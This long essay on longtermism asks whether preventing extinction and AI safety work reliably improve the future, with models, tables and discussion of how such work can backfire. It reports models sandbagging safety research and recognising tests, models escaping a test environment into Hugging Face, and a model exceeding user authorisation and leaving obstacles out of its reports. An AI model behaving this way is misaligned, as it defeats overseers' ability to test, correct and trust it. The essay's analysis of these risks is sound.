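The first premise is the least controversial. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve that plots how much value humanity produces at each moment. This area equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. A typical species lasts about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. Even a million years at today's level of value would be worth 10,000 times as much as the present century. But if the average value per year is negative, a longer future is worse.

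Some of the evidence for the second premise is historical. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts the premise but lists the usual support for it: life expectancy has risen, far fewer children die of infectious diseases, and moral concern has spread from the tribe towards all of humanity. People also steer towards what they want. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, compares this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on these questions suggests that a civilisation able to spread to the stars would find it little harder to spread happiness there.

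The same commenter thinks a surviving future has positive value "but not robustly so", because the historical record is ambiguous. The record looks worse when it includes animals. Kruus points out that many philosophers think most farmed animals have lives that are not worth living. Digital minds might one day outnumber both animals and people. Even if survival has positive value now, that might change. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that impartial reasons for prolonging our species are liable to turn eventually into reasons for ending it.

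The third premise is weaker than it sounds. A world that survives one danger still faces the others, so another catastrophe could soon wipe out the benefit. The worlds that an intervention saves may also be worse than average. MacAskill (2025) observes in *Introducing Better Futures* that a world in need of saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or fragile. If so, a donor who estimates the value of survival from the average surviving future would overestimate what the donation achieves.

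### How good the odds must be

A simple model shows how strong the second premise must be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and a surviving future is worth 1 if it goes well, which has probability *q*, and −*k* if it goes badly.

Expected value of survival: *q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

This is positive when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a bad future would be as bad as a good one is good (*k* = 1), survival is better in expectation when *q* is above 0.5. If it would be nine times as bad, *q* has to exceed 0.9. People who think that hardly any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering will choose a much larger *k*, so *q* has to be closer to 1.

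The model leaves out the deaths of everyone alive when extinction happens. These deaths are a terrible loss, but a tiny one compared with a future of a million years or more, so they affect the answer only if the long-run value is close to zero.

The future after human extinction may not have a value of 0, however, because AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how widely the results could vary. The AI systems might fill space with something valueless such as paperclips, run simulations in which they torture their enemies, or create a society that flourishes on its own terms. Such a civilisation could also follow a pandemic, if AI could already run the economy when the last people died.

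Let *e* be the expected value of whatever follows extinction. Survival is then better when *q* is greater than (*k* + *e*)/(1 + *k*).

| What follows extinction | Required *q* if *k* = 1 | Required *q* if *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A bad successor (*e* = −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Nothing (*e* = 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A fairly good successor (*e* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Two programmes that lower extinction risk equally can therefore differ in outcome robustness. For a programme against asteroid impacts, *e* is probably close to 0. For a programme against AI takeover, *e* could be well above or below 0, and the case for the programme is stronger the worse the AI's civilisation would be. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), because the futures in each category could differ systematically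 in so many ways.

Other civilisations have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens would eventually use the resources humanity leaves behind, and that they would create half as much value as a good human future. Then *e* is 0.25, and for *k* = 1 the required *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the aliens would use the resources to do harm, the required *q* falls. These changes apply only to resources that both humans and aliens could reach, which may be a small share of the total.

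Anyone with a precise *q* can now work out the sign, but someone with an imprecise credence may not be able to. If *k* is 1, *e* is 0 and the evidence supports any *q* from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value of survival ranges from −0.2 to 0.4. Preventing extinction then fails the test of outcome robustness, even though survival has positive expected value across most of the range.

### When good and bad futures look equally likely

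Kruus asks how strong the case for preventing extinction is if we know little or nothing about whether the future will be good or bad overall. Kruus calls this ignorance "axiological cluelessness" (axiology is the study of what is good and bad) and distinguishes two forms. In the strong form, we know nothing about how good or bad things will be thousands to billions of years from now, so we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. In the weak form, we know something, but so little that our decisions should take the uncertainty into account.

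The main evidence for the strong form is the poor record of long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within five years. Karl Popper argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because anyone who could would already have the knowledge.

These points show that nobody can describe the distant future in detail, but not that good and bad futures are equally likely. A general tendency could favour one side even when the details are unpredictable. Someone who cannot predict a single move in a chess game can still expect the stronger player to win. If people usually try to make their lives better, and seldom aim at misery for its own sake, that is some reason to expect a good future. Kruus considers a related objection, that human biology makes it rare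 for a life to be worse than death, and replies that this may not hold for animals or digital minds, but leaves the matter unsettled.

To see what the strong form would imply for funders, Kruus adapts a 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that spending $250 billion on health systems worldwide would cut this century's risk of biological extinction by 1% of its existing level.

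Cost per life-year saved = *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the cost, and *N* is the expected number of such catastrophes this century without the programme. *L* is the number of life-years that each would destroy, and *R* is the share of the risk removed, 0.01. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *L* at 10¹⁶, which is ten billion people for a million years. If the long-run future has an expected value of zero, only people alive today count. At 50 years for each of eight billion people, *L* falls to 4 × 10¹¹. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top global health charities save a life-year for about $100.

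| Expected catastrophes this century (*N*) | Original cost per life-year | Kruus's cost, strong form | Cost with *R* = 0.01, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13–5 | $32–126 | $3,100–12,500 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $7,900–395,000 | $780,000–39 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $4,500–12,600 | $450,000–1.25 million |

The last column corrects an error in Kruus's figures, which fit the formula only if *R* is 0.99, the share of the risk that remains. The original estimates used the share removed. The correction strengthens the paper's main conclusion, because Kruus found that the health charities do better on five of the six estimates, and with the right *R* they do better on all six, by a factor of at least 31.

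It has the opposite effect on the paper's second conclusion. For the weak form, Kruus spreads probability evenly over futures that range from entirely good lives to entirely bad ones, then gradually shifts it towards the good ones. The paper reports that the health programme beats the charities on most estimates once the probability of a mostly good future reaches 50.1%, and so calls the case for preventing extinction quite robust. With *R* at 0.01, the required probability is about 81%, which is higher than many people who lean towards optimism would accept.

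The result also depends on how many people the future holds. With a hundred times as many life-years at stake, the required probability would fall from 81% to 50.3%. Kruus also tests when the future has "astronomical" expected value, which the paper sets at 10¹⁴ good lives, and finds the same pattern. For a future population of 10¹⁸, a 50.01% chance of a good future is enough. If birth rates stay low and only 30 billion more people ever live, no probability is enough.

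If the future population is large enough, reducing extinction risk can thus have high expected value even when a good future is only slightly more likely than a bad one. But whether that value is positive or negative can then depend on a difference of less than one percentage point, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 50.3% chance of a good future from a 49.7% chance. An advocate of precise probabilities can reply that a best guess is unlikely to be so close to 50%. For people with imprecise credences, however, the range of probabilities will include values on both sides of 50%, no matter how many lives are at stake.

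### Risk aversion and the long miserable future

All these calculations treat an equal chance of a very good and a very bad future as neutral, but many people would reject such a gamble. Greaves and colleagues cautioned that aversion to risk in how the world turns out could either strengthen or weaken the reason to prevent extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, constructs a case in which risk aversion gives longtermists, who think that the most urgent priorities concern the far future, a reason to hasten extinction.

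He considers four possible futures. A unit of value is one year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, raise it by the same amount through an imaginary charity that seeks a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Lowering the risk has the highest expected value, about a billion units more than doing nothing, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

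Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which ranks the outcomes and adjusts each one's weight according to its place in the ranking. The best outcome gets a weight of *R*(*p*), where *p* is its probability and *R* now stands for the donor's attitude to risk. The worst gets 1 − *R*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its probability. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights equal the probabilities. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which is moderately cautious. Someone with this attitude values an even chance of 100 units or nothing as much as about 35 units for certain.

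On his figures, the happy future then has a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much although it is a hundred times less likely. This reverses the ranking of the three options, putting the imaginary charity first and preventing extinction last.

Pettigrew does not endorse this as advice. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the theory of value behind it, and he stays neutral on what to conclude. He finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction and for larger or smaller effects of the donation.

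The result is much more sensitive to the probability of the happy future. If that future remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but its probability rises above about 1 in 10,000, preventing extinction ranks first again. The formula heavily discounts very good outcomes that are very improbable, such as Pettigrew's happy future. A donor who gives that future a 10% chance can have the same attitude to risk and still want humanity to survive.

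Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to donors who are not cautious themselves. He imagines a climber who leads seven others on a rope and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should do so. He infers that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too.

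In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the case differently, saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also note that our choices affect who will exist and their attitudes to risk. A risky policy might create cautious people, who would favour the safe policy, while the safe policy would create bold people, who would favour the risky one. Asking what the affected people prefer then gives no stable answer.

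Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to mean evaluating each person's prospects by that person's own standards and then combining the results. But people who exist in only some outcomes have no overall prospect to evaluate, and that includes almost everyone in the far future.

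These replies don't rebut the argument for donors who are themselves very cautious. For them, the most useful reply from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh is that the argument compares too few options. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than turning it into extinction. A donor who fears lasting misery could work against permanent tyranny instead of trying to hasten extinction, which would almost certainly involve violence and might make lasting misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that an early extinction might still be better than a late one if those were the only choices. So their reply defeats the case for hastening extinction, but it doesn't prove that preventing extinction is outcome-robust.

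### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

MacAskill also considers the quality of the future, but starts from a more optimistic view. His "Better Futures" essays divide the problem into Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future with roughly zero value, and Flourishing, how good the future is if we avoid one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future would have 10% of the value of the best feasible one.

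Gain from certain survival: 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value

Gain from perfect flourishing: 80% × 90% = 72%

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. A future at 10% could still be good. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that even a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could be far better than today's world.

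The comparison depends on how good surviving futures would be without help. If they would achieve 90% of the best feasible value, certain survival would add 18% of that value and perfect flourishing only 8%. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, accept that survival would matter more in that case, but they think near-best futures are a narrow target. The ratio of 36 also compares two complete solutions, which no donor can achieve. MacAskill concedes that flourishing is probably harder to influence, calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority.

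A focus on survival can also make the future worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If the present trajectory is worth 100, the government would add 1 by preventing extinction and subtract 5 by lowering civilisation's value. Someone who considered only existential catastrophes would still favour the government. That approach would work if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought rejects this assumption, partly because a permanent dictator could bring about a future of almost any value between those extremes.

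Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift in longtermists' focus over the past few years towards risks from AI other than extinction. She suspects the shift is partly due to social reasons, so she is unsure how much it should change anyone's mind.

### Three targets on the same test

The model with *q*, *k* and *e* can compare preventing extinction with making the future better. Suppose *k* is 1, *e* is 0, *q* is 0.6 and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.002. Raising *q* by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.016, eight times as much. That ratio depends on the invented figures, and one point of *q* may cost far more than one point of survival. The signs of the two effects are more informative than their sizes. If *q* were 0.4, a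 higher chance of survival would make things worse, whereas raising *q* helps at any value of *q*, *k* or *e*.

| Target | What must be true for success to make the future better |
|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | Surviving futures are better on average than what would follow extinction, and the donor is not so averse to risk that the worst futures outweigh the rest |
| Preventing futures of vast suffering | Whatever replaces such a future is less bad, and avoiding it does not cost too much of the good that other futures would contain |
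| Improving futures in which humanity survives | People today can tell which changes are improvements by the right values, and enough of the effect lasts |

The case for preventing vast suffering rests on the weakest assumptions about value. Utilitarians, most religious traditions and people who think the future will be bad on balance can all agree that vast suffering is worth avoiding. But someone who cares only about suffering might accept extinction as a way to avoid it, while others would regard extinction as the loss of nearly everything of value. The case is therefore strongest for work that doesn't affect the chance of survival. Kruus concludes that under strong axiological cluelessness, the only existential risks of astronomical importance are those that also threaten vast suffering. But someone so clueless about the distant future should also doubt that anyone can predict which actions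 would reduce suffering then.

Improving the futures in which humanity survives can be worthwhile even if those futures would not otherwise be good, as long as they can be made better. But it requires a view of what "better" means, and people disagree about that much more than they disagree about torture. Supporters of a campaign to fix one set of values in place would consider it an improvement, while everyone else might consider it a disaster. MacAskill therefore recommends aiming for a state he calls viatopia, in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes major decisions by careful reflection. This approach relies on option value, the value of keeping choices open for people who will know more later, so it depends on those people choosing well.

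Some work could improve the future whether or not humanity stays in control. Giving AI systems good values could help them advise people well, and if they took over anyway, it could make their civilisation kinder. But Forethought expects that many of its proposals for better futures will turn out to be misguided or even harmful on further investigation. A donor who moves from preventing extinction to improving the future may be more certain that they want the result but less certain how to achieve it.

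## Whether interventions reliably lower the risk they target

An intervention meant to lower extinction risk lacks implementation robustness if it is likely to backfire, even if lowering that risk would make the future better. The 10% chance that the donor's AI safety project would backfire was invented, and replacing it with a better estimate requires some idea of how backfires happen. Most of the examples come from AI, where safety researchers often use the same techniques as the people making AI more powerful, and work at the same companies.

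### Safety research that speeds up AI

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general AI ability from safety research. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers worried about AI risk developed the technique for language models at OpenAI, as a first step towards systems that do what people want.

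RLHF also made the models more useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* notes that OpenAI's early version let a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) perform as well as one with 175 billion. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which tries to improve RLHF, concedes that further progress could hasten existential risk from advanced AI.

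Christiano defends his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, so their accidental contributions are a small part of total progress, and that others would have adopted RLHF eventually. He also thinks that avoiding it would have created an overhang, in which AI's abilities go unnoticed for longer and then arrive more abruptly.

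A critic in the comments guessed that ChatGPT, mostly thanks to RLHF, had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which was 2–5% of what the critic estimated as the total for 2023. Christiano replied that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and he estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The critic thought this money did perhaps three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

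They also disagreed about how much credit RLHF deserved for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF and seemed to the critic too badly behaved to sell. But this evidence rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, disputes the claim that others would have done the work anyway, arguing that doing such work early causes more harm than it appears to, even if somebody else would soon have followed. Another of Christiano's commenters pointed out that the claim also undermines the case for RLHF, since the safety benefits would have arrived anyway too. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters,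 but this applies to the harm as well. If others would have done the work anyway, both its benefit and its harm are smaller, but this doesn't show which is larger. Comparing them also requires knowing how far RLHF advanced safety research, which is harder to guess than its effect on investment.

Worries about safety also helped create the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to put humanity's benefit before financial returns. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety. DeepMind, now owned by Google, competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable models.

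Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, doubts that safety-minded people speed up AI as much as critics think by working at AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he imagines that everyone who shares his fears about AI stays away from these companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He also thinks a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. His thought experiment also concerns leaving the industry in 2025. Far fewer competitors could have filled a gap in 2010 or 2015, so founding a company then may have sped up AI much more than leaving one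 would slow it down now.

### False reassurance

A safety technique can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a way to read and control what a model represents internally. It admits that such work may make people less concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that this may encourage companies or countries to race harder. Karnofsky says that a promising but flawed method could also draw researchers away from one that would have worked.

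A safety score is especially likely to give false reassurance when it mostly measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general ability. A company using such benchmarks can report better safety each time it builds a more powerful model, even if the overall risk has gone up.

Safety tests can also mislead when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". But according to the AI newsletter Transformer, OpenAI admits in its safety documentation that if the model deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got similar results on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that tests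 grow more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

There is also evidence that safety tests can restrain a company. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release because tests showed that it was less reliable at explaining what it had done and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra is less clear, since OpenAI released it in November even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A good test result is also weak evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test.

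### Political side effects

Campaigns for AI safety could turn people against it. Karnofsky says that nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of whatever one attempts. He has heard many stories of people who did good safety work but antagonised somebody important. He gives no example of a campaign that made AI policy worse.

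Climate policy is an example of lasting polarisation. Americans' views on global warming have divided much more sharply along party lines since the 1990s, which has made laws harder to pass and easier to reverse. But it is hard to say how much campaigners caused this. Fossil fuel companies and party leaders also worked to shape opinion, and might have done so however tactful the campaigners had been. An AI safety campaign could face similar opposition whether or not it makes mistakes.

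An intervention that protects one country could make war more likely. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises a suggestion from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that the United States and China might avoid an AI arms race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its systems. Better protection against sabotage would then remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky replies that frightened governments might race anyway, because each would expect the other to take the risk.

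The same worry has influenced nuclear policy. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. Neither attacked the other, but that does not show the limits prevented an attack.

Even without a war, a race could cancel out the gains from safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of competition that doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. An intervention meant to keep a careful country ahead could have this effect if rival countries sped up in response.

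Restricting access to AI reduces some risks but can concentrate power. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described how OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first. This gives defenders time to prepare, but it also gives a few organisations abilities that others lack. As Wiblin describes the general dilemma, having fewer AI projects makes it easier to guard against AI systems that escape control, but spreading AI widely makes it harder for any group of people to seize power.

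Karnofsky thinks a takeover by people is probably less likely than one by AI but might be worse, because people are more likely than AI to want others to suffer. A policy that lowers the risk of one kind of takeover but raises the risk of the other could therefore do harm overall. A few months of early access for selected partners is much less than a permanent monopoly, though, so this case shows only how a safety measure can make power more concentrated.

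Biosecurity work can also backfire. Wiblin says that creating new diseases for research is the only other field that needs as much caution as advanced AI. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If so, work meant to protect people from influenza caused a pandemic.

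### The argument of the doomed climber

In all these cases, the harm comes from a side effect, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that a safety measure can be harmful because it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would mean she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

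The version for AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: an AI safety failure will occur. The paper suggests counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
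4. Common Decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask readers which premise is false. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later. For the same reason, the argument has little force against screening DNA orders or storing food.

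One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call Optimism, rejects the first premise. Optimism may depend on nearly perfect safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a safety measure AI fails early and kills 10 million people, and that this ends the danger. With the measure, AI either fails later and kills 100 million or never fails. The measure reduces expected deaths if the chance of the later failure is below 10%. But if the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, that chance has to be below 1 in 800.

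Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is achievable, because safety measures depend on fallible people and physical devices. Safety also requires precise control, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI itself wrote in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

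In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes a warning from OpenAI's November 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when matched coding tasks were framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. This could be a problem for the many optimists who hope to hand much of the safety research over to AI.

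A second reply, Holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but is obviously right because it lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000.

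If companies carry on after the early failure, the later catastrophe could still happen. In the invented figures for AI, the safety measure saves 10 million lives now, so it does harm overall only if it raises the chance of the later catastrophe by more than 1 in 800. The argument against safety therefore works only if early disasters make later ones less likely.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. But they also argue that institutions would probably learn from failures too slowly to keep up with AI. These points are in tension, because allowing a small disaster to happen has little benefit if people learn little from it. And if people would learn a lot from it, they could also learn from near misses before anyone dies, which makes the first premise less plausible.

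A failure in July 2026 offers some evidence about learning. During testing, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber risks. So a failure far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths led to better safeguards. But development continued, and OpenAI restarted the largest paused run on 28 August.

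A third reply, Mitigation, accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to measures such as antiviral drugs, but warn that mitigation may change when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the time before it. A failure that is certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes year 5 and year 15 equally likely, the average date is the same, but expected damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Mitigation could still prevent more damage than this change in timing adds. Cappelen and colleagues also allow that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, as handles fixed to a rock face do for a climber's falls. They say such measures could be a great idea even if the climber gets higher.

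One online reader of Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is partly fair, because anyone who grants the first three premises has already accepted that safety measures make things worse. Another reader objected that the argument overlooks pausing AI development, which many safety advocates consider the central measure and which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. The third premise is most plausible for measures that make AI more useful or more trusted, such as RLHF. A method that only reveals dangerous behaviour may instead lead a company to stop, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

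### Odds of 51 to 49

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone working on a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He expects people to overestimate how reliably their actions do good, and thinks the odds move closer to 50/50 as people discover more considerations.

Suppose a project has a 51% chance of cutting existential risk by 1 percentage point and a 49% chance of adding 1 point.

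Expected reduction: (0.51 × 1) − (0.49 × 1) = 0.02 points

If the harm would be 1.1 points instead of 1, the sign flips:

Expected reduction: (0.51 × 1) − (0.49 × 1.1) = −0.029 points

| Chance of helping | Chance of harm | Expected reduction if either effect is 1 point | Size of harm at which the project breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.002 | 1.004 |

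If the odds that an intervention helps rather than harms are 51 to 49, a donor would need to know the size of the benefit relative to the harm to within about 4%. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI safety research that precisely.

Karnofsky's estimate is a judgement rather than a count of past projects, and it covers more than the kind of backfire described above. He is considering effects over billions of years, and part of his doubt is whether human control of the future would be better than the alternatives. For effects over the next 20 to 50 years, Wiblin thinks some technical work has odds of about 60 to 40, though he expects most of it to make no difference. Karnofsky broadly agrees that a narrower aim makes such odds more reasonable.

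He also accepts that doubling all AI safety work would probably have better odds than 51 to 49, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If 10,000 independent projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping, the chance that they helped overall would be about 98%. But if they all relied on the same assumption, such as that a particular kind of research does not speed up AI, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay at 51%.

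Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, reached a similar view of individual projects. He says that whenever he investigates an AI intervention, he finds it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive" (quoted in MichaelStJules, 2021, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*). He therefore mostly funds work that builds knowledge and trains talented people. This can backfire too, since a trained researcher may go on to make AI more powerful.

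An AI safety researcher replied in the same discussion that this was too pessimistic about technical work. He imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a new board game, one of which spends an hour studying the rules while the other watches television. The first team has had no feedback and may be fooling itself about its strategy, but he would still bet on it. The analogy supports the idea that trying to solve a problem usually helps. But studying a board game's rules doesn't make the opponent stronger, so the analogy leaves out the main worry about AI safety work, which is that it could strengthen the systems it is meant to make safe.

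### What makes a backfire less likely

A mistake does less damage if it can be reversed. OpenAI could end its training pause after two weeks, but nobody can withdraw a published technique or undo the founding of a company. Laws fall in between. Karnofsky warns that giving a government a new power is not a neutral way to keep options open, because a later government may use it badly.

Early feedback helps people notice mistakes before they grow. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive them and then check whether their methods detect the deception. Karnofsky thinks AI safety now offers many projects like this, where people can tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves. But a method that detects deception in a model trained to deceive may miss it in a model that learned to deceive on its own. Researchers also learn little from such feedback about whether their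 work made a race or a seizure of power more likely.

Side effects matter most when the main benefit is uncertain. *X-Risk Analysis* advises researchers to report effects on general ability alongside safety results, and to aim for safety gains that ordinary progress would not have brought. For instance, a project to make models express the right degree of confidence would be better than one that only makes them more accurate. The researcher with the board game suggests going through publications case by case and removing whatever creates the risk. He thinks most technical safety work has little downside, while MichaelStJules thinks much of it involves trade-offs. For example, research that teaches AI human values might prevent extinction but make a future of vast suffering more likely if the AI learned those values slightly wrong.

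Some measures also reduce several risks at once. Karnofsky favours security that stops anyone, including a company's chief executive, from secretly training an AI system to be loyal to them. This protects against both power-hungry people and AI systems that tamper with their successors. It helps even if only some companies adopt it. If attackers sabotage seven out of ten companies, the world still has three trustworthy sources of AI. Protection against theft helps less when only some companies adopt it, because thieves can steal a similar model from the least secure company.

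Choosing interventions by these features tends to favour those with small effects. A project that changes little has few side effects, and one that is easy to reverse may not last long enough to affect the far future. Karnofsky says people who want a small but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare instead.

How much expected risk reduction this caution gives up depends on the odds. Suppose a reliable project is certain to remove 0.01 points of risk. The project with odds of 51 to 49 removes twice as much in expectation, but the reliable one does better if the possible harm is just over 2% larger than estimated. With odds of 60 to 40, the less reliable project removes 20 times as much in expectation as the reliable one, and the harm would have to be almost 50% larger than estimated before the reliable project did better.

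## Unknown considerations and the claim that no intervention is robust

An intervention may have decisive effects that nobody has thought of, and even a donor who knew the odds of every backfire described so far would miss them. DiGiovanni argues in a series of essays that, because of such effects, people who care impartially about everyone, including everyone in the far future, have no reason to rank any intervention above another. If he is right, no intervention is robust to unknown considerations, so this kind of robustness cannot be a reason to choose one over another.

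### Simple and complex cluelessness

The argument builds on a distinction that Greaves drew in *Cluelessness* (2016). She imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both the helper and the lady, who in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help.

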